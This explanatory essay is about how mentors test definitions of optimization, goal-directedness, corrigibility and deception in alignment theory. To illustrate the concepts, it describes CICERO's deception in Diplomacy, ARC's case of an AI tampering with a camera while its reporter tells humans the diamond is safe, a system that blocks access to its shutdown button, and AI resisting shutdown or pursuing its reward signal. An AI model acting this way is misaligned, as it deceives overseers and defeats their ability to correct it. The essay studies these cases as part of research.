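# How mentors test proposed definitions of agency, goals, corrigibility and deception

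## What a definition in alignment theory is for, and how it can fail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Its theoretical branch works more with concepts and mathematics than with running systems, and much of that work is writing definitions. A definition states, in words or mathematics, when a concept such as optimization or deception applies to a system, or to what degree. Junior researchers are often asked to write one, usually without an experiment that could settle whether it is right, so their mentors have to test it mainly by argument.

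Suppose, as an illustration, that a mentee has to define optimization and offers this: a system optimizes for X if X is higher with the system present than it would be without it. In symbols, a system S optimizes for X when

X(world with S) > X(world without S).

The attempt has merits. It is short, uses no psychological vocabulary, and applies to people, firms and programs alike. A gardener raises the harvest of a vegetable plot, so she counts as optimizing for vegetables, and the size of the gap between the two worlds measures how much she optimizes. Theorists have also taken the idea seriously. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* is about definitions of nearly this form, which compare the actual world with one where the system does not exist or has been randomly scrambled.

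### The concepts

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour or workings centre on reaching some goal. Examples include a falcon changing course when its prey turns and a delivery robot finding another corridor when someone locks a door.

Optimization means pushing a situation towards a small set of target outcomes, though theorists dispute the exact definition. Someone who rearranges a suitcase until the lid shuts is optimizing. A training procedure also optimizes when it adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, step by step, until the network's errors are small.

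A system has agency when it acts on its surroundings to achieve some end. A dog walking to its water bowl has agency, unlike a rolling billiard ball. Software that plans and books a trip seems to have more agency than a program that labels faces in photographs. Some authors treat agency and goal-directedness as the same thing.

A corrigible AI system accepts and supports correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, presented the notion in *New paper* (2014), which says that a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. The standard example is a system that shuts down when someone presses a button and does nothing to keep the button from being pressed, much as a learner driver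 lets the instructor brake. The wording is still changing. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, refers to goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels". MIRI's researchers also wanted to remove any incentive for the system to cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, on the grounds that an agent may do well to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

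Deception is, roughly, causing another to believe something false, as a car seller does by winding back the mileage counter. CICERO, an AI system Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England protection there. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this case and defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals, because it is hard to tell whether AI systems have them. Others would require intention. Even for lying between humans, there is no universally accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*.

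### Policy, utility function, description length

Mathematical versions of these concepts use a small set of tools, and a thermostat set to 19 degrees can illustrate three of them.

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action for every situation or history it may meet. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. We can write this policy as a function π, with π(17) = on and π(20) = off.

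A utility function gives each outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for what the system or its owner prefers. For the thermostat, one could choose u(T) = −|T − 19|, so that a room at 19 degrees scores 0 and a room at 17 degrees scores −2. When outcomes are uncertain, theorists multiply each number by its probability and add the results to get the expected utility. A policy that leaves the room at 17 degrees half the time and at 19 the other half has an expected utility of ½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1. To "maximize expected utility" is to follow the policy with the highest expected utility.

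Description length measures simplicity as the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. The thermostat's rule fits in one line of code. A timetable that turns the heating on or off by coin toss for each minute of a year has 525,600 random entries, so the shortest program for it will almost certainly need about 525,600 bits. A theorist who wants to exclude contrived goals can require that a goal have a short description.

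### What the definitions are for

Arguments about the dangers of AI depend on these words. One familiar argument is that a capable goal-directed system will resist being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal while it is off. If "goal-directed" means that a system keeps returning to some outcome after disturbances, a thermostat qualifies, yet thermostats don't resist being switched off. The argument therefore needs either a stronger sense of "goal-directed" or an explanation of why being capable would make such a system resist. Until someone specifies which, nobody can tell which AI systems the argument covers.

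Dovetail is a small group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, a main reason for this work is that everyone who now believes powerful AI poses an existential risk does so because of conceptual arguments, which offer little precise guidance on how to proceed safely. The group is betting that many parts of these arguments can become theorems, which require defined terms.

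Dovetail also bets that the safety of an AI system depends largely on general properties of its architecture, such as how strong an optimizer it is and whether it optimizes only within a limited domain. The other hope is that, with a good enough definition, someone might examine a program for such a property before running it. The mentee's definition is poorly suited to this because applying it requires comparing the world that contains the system with a world that lacks it, and the program's code alone does not determine how either would go.

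An older dispute in biology shows why that complaint does not by itself refute the definition. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that people reliably judge which processes have goals even though they cannot observe the program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the objection unconvincing because it confuses what makes something goal-directed with how anyone can tell. Likewise, a definition of optimization could be correct but useless to an inspector, who would then need a separate test. Such a test could work well on familiar systems without stating what optimization is.

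### Five ways to fail

A definition is too broad if it covers things that the concept excludes. Nagel objected to Mayr that the knee reflex follows an evolved program but intuitively has no goal. The mentee's definition similarly includes a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't optimize anything.

A definition is too narrow if it excludes things that belong. For example, a definition of goals that requires conscious intention excludes a tadpole's development into a frog, which Nagel regarded as a clear case of a goal-directed process. Cases that a definition wrongly includes or excludes are its counterexamples. In an edge case, by contrast, intuitions are weak or divided, and a definition may reasonably go either way.

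Some definitions apply to everything. A falling stone has a goal under the definition "a system has a goal if its behaviour maximizes some utility function", because we can choose a utility function that scores falling highest. Theorists call a trivial or unwanted way of satisfying a definition a degenerate solution.

A definition can also fail by being circular, as in "a goal-directed system is one that pursues a goal", which does not explain what a goal is.

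The last failure is the easiest to miss: a definition can be precise about the wrong thing. Let a system be corrigible if it powers down within one second of every press of its shutdown button. A stopwatch settles whether a system meets this standard, and a system that keeps everyone out of the room with the button meets it perfectly. The one-second rule captures a proxy, a quantity that goes along with the concept in familiar cases but can come apart from it in others. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth's term for a formulation that holds even when something optimizes hard against it is a "true name".)

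How much a counterexample should count depends on the kind of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes stipulative definitions, which assign a meaning, from descriptive ones, which have to fit existing usage. A descriptive definition may be adequate in the weak sense that no actual counterexample exists, or in the stronger sense that none is possible. Alignment theorists mostly need the stronger sense, because their definitions have to cover systems nobody has built.

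Explication lies between the two kinds. It keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ordered pair as an example. Set theorists define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. An odd consequence is that x is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea. Mathematicians do not mind, because the definition guarantees the one thing they need, which is that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match. Definitions in alignment theory are often explications. A mentee may therefore set aside an odd verdict on a strange case if the definition still serves its purpose in the argument about risk. But the mentee cannot stipulate a new meaning for "goal-directed" and keep using conclusions that rested on the old one.

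### A cat at a mousehole

Fixing one of these failures tends to cause another. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces this pattern through attempts since the 1940s to define goals by behaviour, without mentioning minds or purposes. He asks whether any such analysis can avoid counterexamples, circularity and triviality all at once.

In its basic form, the theory counts a system as goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Behaviour is plastic if the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances within a certain range and stays on course. The falcon meets both conditions, and so does the human body as it holds its temperature at 37°C.

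Some goal-directed systems never reach their goals. A machine may overshoot its target every time. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird equally well, and there is no successful catch to show which goal the cat has.

The natural repair is to define the cat's goal by what it would do. Its goal is to catch a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it by persistent means. Tugby gives a counterexample. Suppose the owner would hand the cat a piece of salmon at the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat was after a mouse all along, but the conditional is false, so the definition is too narrow. One can fix this case with a device that David Lewis introduced for a similar problem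 about properties such as fragility, by requiring that the cat keep the relevant psychological and physical properties throughout. The fix doesn't handle outside interference, as when a bird of prey hunts in a place where odd shadows disorient it, so that it wounds its prey but never kills it. The revised definition is also too broad, because the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it wasn't crouching there to get cream.

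Another philosopher, Andrew Woodfield, considered a clause to exclude interference, on which the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if no obstacles had been present. But nobody can list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of any outcome. A theorist might instead define an artefact's goal by its designer's intentions. As Tugby points out, that explains one purposive notion by another, and a weapon might also be organized to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

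Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition can work, but he takes the record as a reason to consider goal-directedness a real property that theorists cannot reduce to facts about what a system would do. That view alone does little to help someone who wants to examine a program for goals. The counterexamples are also open to challenge, because each one stipulates what the animal is really after and then shows that the definition gives a different answer. A determined behaviourist could reply that there is no fact about what the animal is after beyond what it would do.

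### Who does the testing

Junior researchers hear these objections from fellowship mentors, doctoral supervisors and senior colleagues who comment on drafts. Dovetail's call for fellows (2025) described a ten-week fellowship in a group of roughly four to six people plus two leaders, with regular one-on-one check-ins and two to five meetings a week. The work is purely mathematical, and part of it is "finding useful formal definitions of relevant concepts". Most of the ideas start out "pre-mathematical", so the first job is to translate them into a suitable formalism. New people need about six weeks to get up to speed, and results seem to take longer than the ten weeks. Dovetail's *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026) advertised another ten-week round, again with one-on-one mentorship.

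A bad definition can last much longer than a bad idea in a laboratory, which is often abandoned within a week. The theorems a mentee proves about a definition remain valid even if it misses the concept. Experiments on AI systems are of limited help, since measuring how deceptive a model is requires first deciding what counts as deception. Dovetail concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that the task is to find definitions that become generally agreed. Until a definition is generally agreed, a mentor's objection in the second week may be the only thing that stops a mentee from spending the remaining eight weeks on the wrong quantity.

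A mentor who rejects a definition because a bottle cap is obviously not an optimizer assumes that they can already tell which things are optimizers. Okasha criticizes a similar assumption by Mayr and Nagel, who thought they knew which phenomena are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their theories against those judgments. He doubts that they were entitled to do this, partly because "goal-directed" is neither a technical term in biology nor widely used there, and people may be projecting goals onto nature. The mentor's objection is stronger if they can also explain what goes wrong in the argument about risk when bottle caps count as optimizers.

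## How mentors question a mentee's definition

In the summer of 2022, John Wentworth mentored junior researchers in MATS, a training programme for alignment research, and tried out his ideas about how people learn to do theory. His *MATS Models* describes the workshops in enough detail that another mentor could repeat them. Participants worked in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who helped the others put their ideas into words and wrote up the results. Several of the workshops are useful for testing definitions.

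### Demanding examples

The simplest exercise needs two people and a technical paper from a field they don't know. One reads the abstract and stops after every sentence to give a concrete example of what it might be about, guessing instead of looking terms up. The other complains that the example isn't concrete enough. They then do the same with an abstract concept that one of them explains. Wentworth says practically nobody complains enough, so he tells people to overdo it.

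Wentworth introduces the exercise with a habit of the physicist Richard Feynman, who pictured an object that met each condition of a theorem as mathematicians listed them. If the conclusion was false of his object, he told them the theorem was false. A mentor can test a definition the same way, by picturing an object that satisfies it clause by clause and then looking at the result. The mentee's first definition, that a system optimizes for X if X is higher with the system than without it, has only one clause. The object only has to raise something, so the mentor soon thinks of the bottle cap.

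In another exercise, participants look for three examples of a concept, such as optimization, that are unlike any they have thought of before. Wentworth finds that this pushes people towards borderline cases, where they notice which parts of the concept are essential. The exercise stays difficult for experienced people too, because they have already used the obvious examples.

### From a story to a formula

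In Wentworth's conjecture workshop, one person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture while a partner, the facilitator, asks questions. Most of the work is defining the terms in the conjecture. Wentworth uses a party as his running example.

The session starts with a story in which Wentworth wants ten people in one room for a party on a particular night. If each of them had 20 options for the evening, there would be 20¹⁰ combinations, about ten trillion, and all ten coming to the party would be one of them.

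The next step is to make a concrete claim about the story, namely that the invitations must all give the same time and place because the party will fail if half the guests get different details. During these two steps, the facilitator keeps asking for physical examples and asking what each vague phrase corresponds to physically.

Next the pair state the general claim that a system's actions have to "point in the same direction" to steer part of the world into a small set of states. The facilitator has the partner repeat this slowly several times, names each important thing in it, and asks what kind of thing it is. For instance, a "direction" could be a set of outcomes or a function from outcomes to numbers.

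The partner writes a formal statement only at this stage. Wentworth's own rough attempt requires many of the actions to choose outcomes that rank near the top by the expected logarithm of a probability taken from the states in which the party succeeds. If anything is still vague, the pair go back to the story.

The last step is the "wiggle" check. Wentworth writes that the key to many proofs in school geometry was to picture the diagram wiggling and see which parts were free to move. Here the pair picture their example and vary whatever the formula leaves open. They also look for ways the example can naturally vary but the formula cannot. A mismatch in either direction means the formula does not yet express the idea.

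### The first definition under questioning

Suppose the mentee brings the definition of optimization to such a session and uses the gardener as the story, with invented figures. The gardener rents a plot, waters and weeds it, and picks 40 kg of tomatoes. The facilitator asks what X is physically, and the mentee settles on the kilograms picked by 30 September. The concrete claim is that the plot would have yielded less without the gardener, and the general claim is the definition itself.

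Now the facilitator asks what kind of thing each term is. S is a physical system, in this case a person. X is a function that gives each possible history of the world a number. The "world with S" is the actual history, which we can call w. The "world without S" is also a history, but an imaginary one, so the definition needs something that produces it from w and S. If R (for "removal") is the function that does this, the formal statement is:

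S optimizes for X in w when X(w) > X(R(w, S)).

The original wording left R implicit in the word "without". In the wiggle check, the mentee varies R and keeps the rest of the story fixed, including the gardener, the work and the 40 kg.

| What "without the gardener" means | Harvest without her | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| She vanishes at midsummer and nobody takes over | 25 kg | +15 kg |
| She never rented the plot, and it stayed a lawn | 0 kg | +40 kg |
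| She never rented the plot, and the next person on the waiting list did | 45 kg | −5 kg |
| Her body is there but moves at random and tramples the seedlings | 5 kg | +35 kg |

The gap was supposed to measure how much she optimizes, but it ranges from −5 to +40 kg even though nothing about her changes. With the waiting list, she does not count as optimizing for tomatoes at all.

The formula can also miss a goal that people would recognize. People would say the gardener is trying to grow tomatoes in large part because she would water more in a dry summer and put up nets if birds came. The formula ignores what she would do in other conditions, because it compares only one actual history with one imaginary history. If hail destroys every plant in July, before anything is ripe, the harvest is zero with or without her, so she fails the definition however hard she worked.

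A facilitator who follows Wentworth's rules asks about these degrees of freedom but doesn't answer the questions or suggest a fix. The mentee is left with a narrower problem than before, which is to work out what "without the system" means.

### Facilitators and critics

Wentworth bases the rule against steering on a view he attributes to Nate Soares of MIRI, though he says the description is his own and that he hasn't asked whether Soares endorses it. On this view, the hard part of theory is turning a vague intuition into something rigorous, and at most two people can do it together, with the second as facilitator. At a minimum, the facilitator just listens, like the rubber duck programmers explain their bugs to. A skilled facilitator also asks for examples, summarizes what they have understood and restates the core idea. They don't suggest strategies, solutions or ways the idea could fail,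 because a listener can easily replace a vague idea with one of their own.

Taken literally, this means that a facilitator who thinks of the bottle cap should keep it to themselves.

Paul Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a research method around the role of the critic. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a solution, and a "breaker", who describes how it might fail. ARC recommended the report as the clearest way to understand its methodology.

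Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. It chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show, so it might choose to tamper with the camera. The researchers want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on simple situations, where humans are sure of the answers, and hopes that it will also be honest in complicated ones.
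2. The breaker describes a test case in which the AI system and the humans both reason with networks of linked variables, but their networks differ.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do there, which is to translate the system's conclusions into the variables humans use.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. It works out what a human would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

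The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one. When the system tampers with the camera well enough to fool people, the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

The breaker only has to show that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a strategy to which they can't find a counterexample, even after trying hard. They had not found such a strategy when ARC published *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to try. For every strategy it had thought of, ARC could describe a situation in which the strategy would fail, but it left open whether such situations would come up in practice.

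The builder-breaker method was meant for training strategies, and disputes over definitions are harder to settle. Christiano and colleagues chose questions with uncontroversial answers, so the builder and breaker can agree on whether the diamond is there and whether the reporter has answered wrongly. When a breaker presents a strange machine as a counterexample to a definition of optimization, the builder can reply that the machine really does optimize. The breaker then has to argue that it doesn't, as well as defend the example itself.

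Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) applies the method to clarifying concepts. Demski regards it as a cooperative game in which each player is mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. He also thinks a helpful counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. By that standard, the bottle cap is a better counterexample than the waiting list. The mentee can answer the waiting list example by choosing another meaning for "without", but the bottle cap is a problem under nearly every meaning.

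In Demski's account, objections become more formal as the proposal does. A breaker who thinks an informal proposal is doomed should give an informal counterexample. A small technical objection is therefore a good sign for the builder, because it suggests the breaker finds the idea plausible and wants to see the details.

If the builder claims only that something is probable, Demski requires the breaker's counterexample to be probable enough to matter. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coin tosses will come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a safety argument. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. Appealing to probability helps less with a definition, which also has to hold for merely possible systems.

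### What each role risks

A good facilitator can help a mentee state the wrong idea precisely. The questions in the gardener session exposed a gap only because the mentee's own example happened to reveal it. If a mentee thinks only of people with obvious intentions, a facilitator who never offers an example may not lead them to consider a bottle cap. The rule is also hard to keep, because asking "what does 'without' mean here?" already points to the weak spot.

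Critics can make people abandon an idea while it is still too vague to tell whether the objection applies. They can also distort how the idea develops. In the comments on Demski's post, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The example was a simple training scheme that rewards an AI system for approaching diamonds. A breaker points out that the system might come to care about the reward signal instead, and people conclude that simple schemes won't work, when they could have investigated when the failure occurs.

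Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with an argument or an experiment, and that the problem might be treating counterexamples as knockdown arguments. TurnTrout accepted that the complaint was about the game as people usually play it, not the ideal version. The same habit harms work on definitions, where people can keep adding clauses to answer each counterexample, as in the example of the cat at the mousehole. At some point it is better to ask whether the approach is wrong.

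Which role a mentor should take depends mostly on whether the mentee has a statement yet. If the mentee can't say what kind of thing each term refers to, there is no definite claim for a counterexample to refute, so the facilitator's questions are more useful. Once there is a formula, staying polite risks letting the mentee spend weeks proving theorems about a flawed definition. Demski would bring the critic in earlier than Wentworth would, since his breaker attacks informal sketches too. Nobody seems to have tested which order produces better definitions. A mentor can at least tell the mentee which role the mentor is playing, because a facilitator who asks "what do you mean by 'without'?" wants information, while a critic may be raising an objection.

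### A definition that changed under supervision

One mentee publicly documented what happened to a definition over several months. LessWrong's *goal directedness* page, which indexes posts on that forum, lists Morgan Rogers as the author and 8 January 2022 as the date of the first entry. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had reviewed the literature on goal-directedness with two colleagues, supervised the project. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for work on risks from AI, paid for it.

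In the first entry, *Goal-directedness*, Rogers calls an agent goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does. A falling ball scores low, because "it wants to reach the ground" is no simpler than a description of the fall. Rogers hoped to turn this into a number computable in at least one standard model of decision-making, and expected small changes in the agent or its surroundings to change the number only a little.

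In the comments, a reader proposed instead that a system is more goal-directed the more reliably it gets from many starting points to a few end states. The reader also mentioned the ability to avoid predators and obstacles. Rogers replied that goal-directedness should not depend on competence. A zebra that swims across a river as fast as it can is equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

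That principle created a problem for Rogers's own definition. In a later post, also titled *Goal-directedness*, Rogers describes a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. "It wants sugar" explains the behaviour reasonably well, but "it wants to be in the trap" explains it better, because the wasp ends up there. A weak chess player who loses most games raises the same problem, because the definition may favour the explanation that the player is trying to lose.

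Rogers's repair was to let an explanation include the agent's limits as well as its goal. The agent may reason imperfectly, know only part of the situation or have false beliefs about how the world works. One example is an animal that can't tell poisonous berries from nutritious ones. If a poisonous berry is worth −100 and a nutritious one +2, and one plant in 40 is poisonous, the average value of a berry is

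(1/40) × (−100) + (39/40) × 2 = −0.55.

An animal that avoids all the berries looks irrational to an observer who can tell them apart. But its behaviour fits the goal of eating well once the observer accounts for its poor eyesight.

With this repair, one can reconcile almost any behaviour with almost any goal by adding enough limits and false beliefs. Rogers guards against this by counting complexity against an explanation, since every departure from an accurate picture of the world makes the explanation more complex. The result then depends heavily on how one measures complexity, and Rogers had already found that the choice of programming language can reverse a comparison. In a language with the commands "multiply by 8" and "multiply by 3", multiplying a number by 8 takes one command and multiplying it by 9 takes two. If the language has "multiply by 2" instead of "multiply by 8", multiplying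 by 8 takes three commands and multiplying by 9 still takes two. Wentworth's wiggle check is designed to find this kind of mismatch, because the language can vary while the wasp stays the same.

Two further posts dealt with complexity. By the second, the grant had run out, and Rogers planned to finish the project as a hobby. The pieces did not yet form the quantitative definition hoped for in the first entry, and the introduction to the series, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, still calls it an "ongoing attempt".

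The definition did improve in the meantime, and could now correctly describe a wasp that it had previously misdescribed. It is hard to say how much of this was due to mentoring. Shimi's review gave Rogers a list of existing definitions and criteria to start from, and Shimi commented on at least one draft, but Rogers raised the objection about competence in a reply to a stranger.

### Dovetail's fellowships

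Alex Altair, who founded Dovetail, has been unusually open about its first fellowship. The fellowship followed a project Altair led in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Fourteen people applied, Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a participant from the earlier project joined them. The four fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February Altair had spent about $24,000 on their pay, for roughly 1,000 hours of work.

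The fellows spent most of the planned three months getting up to speed, as had happened at AI Safety Camp. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They wrote no papers, and Altair did not think they had results worth one yet. Altair extended the fellowship by four months. The three months may still fit Dovetail's later estimate of six weeks, because the fellows worked fewer hours than planned, and 1,000 hours divided among four fellows is about six full-time weeks each.

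*Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of its publications, also contains many explanations and a few results. In one result, Dovetail proved a version of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 claim that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Dovetail's version covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment. Altair encourages people to write explanations partly because doing so shows them where their understanding stops, but admits that it takes time away from new research.

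Altair also described some problems with the mentoring. Each fellow chose a different project, so they collaborated less, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of all four. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins. Looking back, Altair would have had the fellows present their projects to each other a few weeks in. A mentor who can't follow the mathematics can still ask for examples, but is unlikely to notice when a formula is less specific than the idea it is meant to capture.

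Dovetail had a grant for its 2025 round from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and could extend some fellowships from ten weeks to a year. It also used a more elaborate selection process. Applicants had two interviews, spent six to ten hours writing a project proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200, and defended the proposal in a third interview. Every fellow had to produce a write-up at the end of the ten weeks.

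That cohort finished with public talks, which *Dovetail* announced in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*. In January 2026 Santiago Cifuentes presented an extension of a theorem that, roughly speaking, sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. His version covers agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Léo Cymbalista gave an introduction to computational mechanics, and talks on world models and the reward hypothesis followed in February. The later fellows had more to present than the first group, but they had also passed a harder selection and built on a year of Dovetail's explanations, so we can't tell from the talks how much the mentoring added.

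### What the self-reports cannot show

People told Wentworth that they got a lot out of doing his workshops once, but he has "no idea" how often someone would need to repeat them or whether the skills last. Another exercise, on designing quick experiments, depended heavily on his personal feedback, so even if its benefits last, another mentor might not be able to reproduce them.

There seems to be no published survey or controlled comparison of mentoring in alignment theory. The available evidence is reports by mentors and mentees about programmes they took part in, and none of those described here had a comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the fellows improved because of the mentoring or because they spent several hundred hours on the subject. Selection makes the effect of mentoring even harder to judge. Altair turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too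 weak, and in 2025 fellowship extensions depended on how the first weeks had gone, so the people who stayed longest were those already doing well.

Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a definition is right, because a mentee can enjoy a session and leave with a clearer formula that still formalizes the wrong quantity. Altair received almost entirely positive feedback, some of it anonymous, but took only limited comfort from it, having repeatedly seen other people attract funding and participants for projects that were clearly a poor use of both.

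Researchers could get better evidence from a small experiment. They could give two groups of newcomers a set of published definitions that have known counterexamples, put one group through Wentworth's workshops and the other through the same number of hours of reading, and count how many counterexamples each group finds a month later. This would test whether people learn to find counterexamples that experts already accept, but not whether they can judge a new case on which experts disagree.

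## Intuitive and edge cases: definitions of optimization

Every counterexample rests on someone's judgement about a case. When a mentor says a bottle cap obviously doesn't optimize anything, the mentee can reasonably ask why that judgement should count against a definition.

Philosophers often treat such judgements as scientists treat experimental data. A theory has to account for them, and getting many clear cases wrong counts heavily against it. But scientists occasionally discard a reading when a well-tested theory implies that the instrument was faulty. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes a similar practice of giving judgements about cases "substantive but finite amounts of weight". An analysis that is simple and appealing in its own right can outweigh a judgement that doesn't fit. The philosopher Robert Cummins found the comparison with data weak because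 a scientist can check one thermometer against another, but nobody has a second way to find out whether a bottle cap optimizes.

How strongly an intuition counts as evidence depends largely on how people acquired it. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* gives the example of a gut feeling that White stands better in a chess position, which is weak evidence from a beginner but strong evidence from a grandmaster, who has analysed many positions and learned from wins and losses. The strangeness of quantum superposition is a poor argument against quantum mechanics, because our physical intuitions come from experience with medium-sized objects.

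People get constant feedback on their predictions of what gardeners and dogs will do next, but none on whether a ball rolling into a dip counts as an "optimizer". So a definition of optimization that excludes gardeners is probably wrong, while one that gives a surprising answer about the ball may be fine.

### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a way to put a number on optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count all the possible outcomes, N, then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, n, according to the optimizer's own preferences. If all outcomes are equally likely without optimization, then

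optimization power = log₂(N / n).

A panel of ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Someone wants the first eight switches on and doesn't care about the other two. If she succeeds, only 4 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good as hers, so her score is log₂(1,024 / 4) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits, one for each switch she had to get right. If she instead ranks settings by how many of the eight are on, and gets seven on, 36 settings are at least as good as hers and her score drops to about 4.8 bits.

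The score depends on whose preferences one uses. For someone who wanted all eight switches off, having all eight on is among the worst settings, so every setting is at least as good and the score is 0.

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened anyway. If worn springs leave each switch on 90% of the time, all eight are on with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and the same result counts as only 1.2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, makes this explicit by assuming a "default distribution" over the outcomes we expect if we do nothing or take some default action. As with the gardener, someone has to choose what to compare the result with.

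Besides a high score, Yudkowsky requires that we have no better description of the system that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads hits a small target over many tosses, but it fails this requirement because "the coin always wants to come up heads" adds nothing to "the coin always comes up heads". Describing a system as an optimizer is useful when we can't predict its steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this requirement concerns the observer's knowledge more than the physical system. A powerful enough mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the person wants.

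One reader objected that finding the highest of many peaks seems to take more optimization than climbing a single hill, even when both results are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that the objection was about effort, which varies between minds. He cited a recently developed program that plays provably correct checkers. He thought the reader's argument implied that checkers would no longer require any optimization, because solving it would be as deterministic as "water running downhill". His own condition has a similar problem, since anyone with the source code of a checkers program already has a mechanical description of it.

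### The lid and the liver

A developer who uses reinforcement learning to select a neural network that earns a high reward might unknowingly select one that is itself optimizing for something that has only coincided with the reward so far. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, wanted a definition of optimization that would let him detect this by examining the algorithm before anyone deployed it. A definition that requires behaviour to be hard to predict mechanically fails here, because someone who has the code can compute what it does.

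In August 2018 Filan published two counterexamples to definitions that, like the mentee's first attempt, compare the world with and without a system. The first is a bottle cap, which Filan considers just a rigid object, designed by an optimizer who wanted the water to stay in. Abram Demski came up with this example in conversation, and Filan later gave him between half and all of the credit.

Filan himself did not find the lid example very compelling. Yudkowsky's extra condition already excludes the lid, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than anything about goals. But Filan was uncomfortable relying on that condition. Some systems fall short of the best result in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and he thought these should surely still count as optimizers.

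Filan's second counterexample is his own liver, which is complex and hard to describe, so the appeal to simplicity doesn't help. Without it he would die and stop earning money, and his bank balance would be much lower. With the rest of his body working as it does, it is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do differently that would make him much richer. Under the definition, the liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say it breaks down toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

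Readers suggested repairs to the definition. One observed that optimizers had produced both objects, and proposed that the definition really describes things "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without it. The reader then added the condition that the optimizer must be among the thing's causes. Another reader argued that the liver affects the bank account only through health, so we should call it a health optimizer. That requires a rule for where to stop along the chain of effects, because otherwise we could describe every object as maximizing exactly the effects it has.

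Another reader required an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and link what it senses to the option it takes in a way that tends to raise some objective. The lid fails because it senses nothing and has only one option. The liver senses blood but not bank balances, so it can't be optimizing bank balances. Whether bubbles in boiling water qualify depends on whether a bubble has the "option" of moving another way, which the reader was content to leave open. That is reasonable for an edge case, as long as nothing important depends on the answer.

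The bubble example came from a more radical objection, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a thing works. Bubbles grow, split, merge and die much as bacteria do, but nobody takes them for agents, because we know the physics. Filan's counterexample was a machine that runs UCB, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. He can understand the machine down to the physical level, and it still seems to him to be running an optimization algorithm. This is another appeal to intuition, but a fairly strong one, because he knows the algorithm well and people designed UCB to optimize.

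### Requiring an internal search

Filan didn't offer his own definition, but he expected a good one to refer to a system's internal workings. He called gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because he could see from the procedure that each step improves the objective a little.

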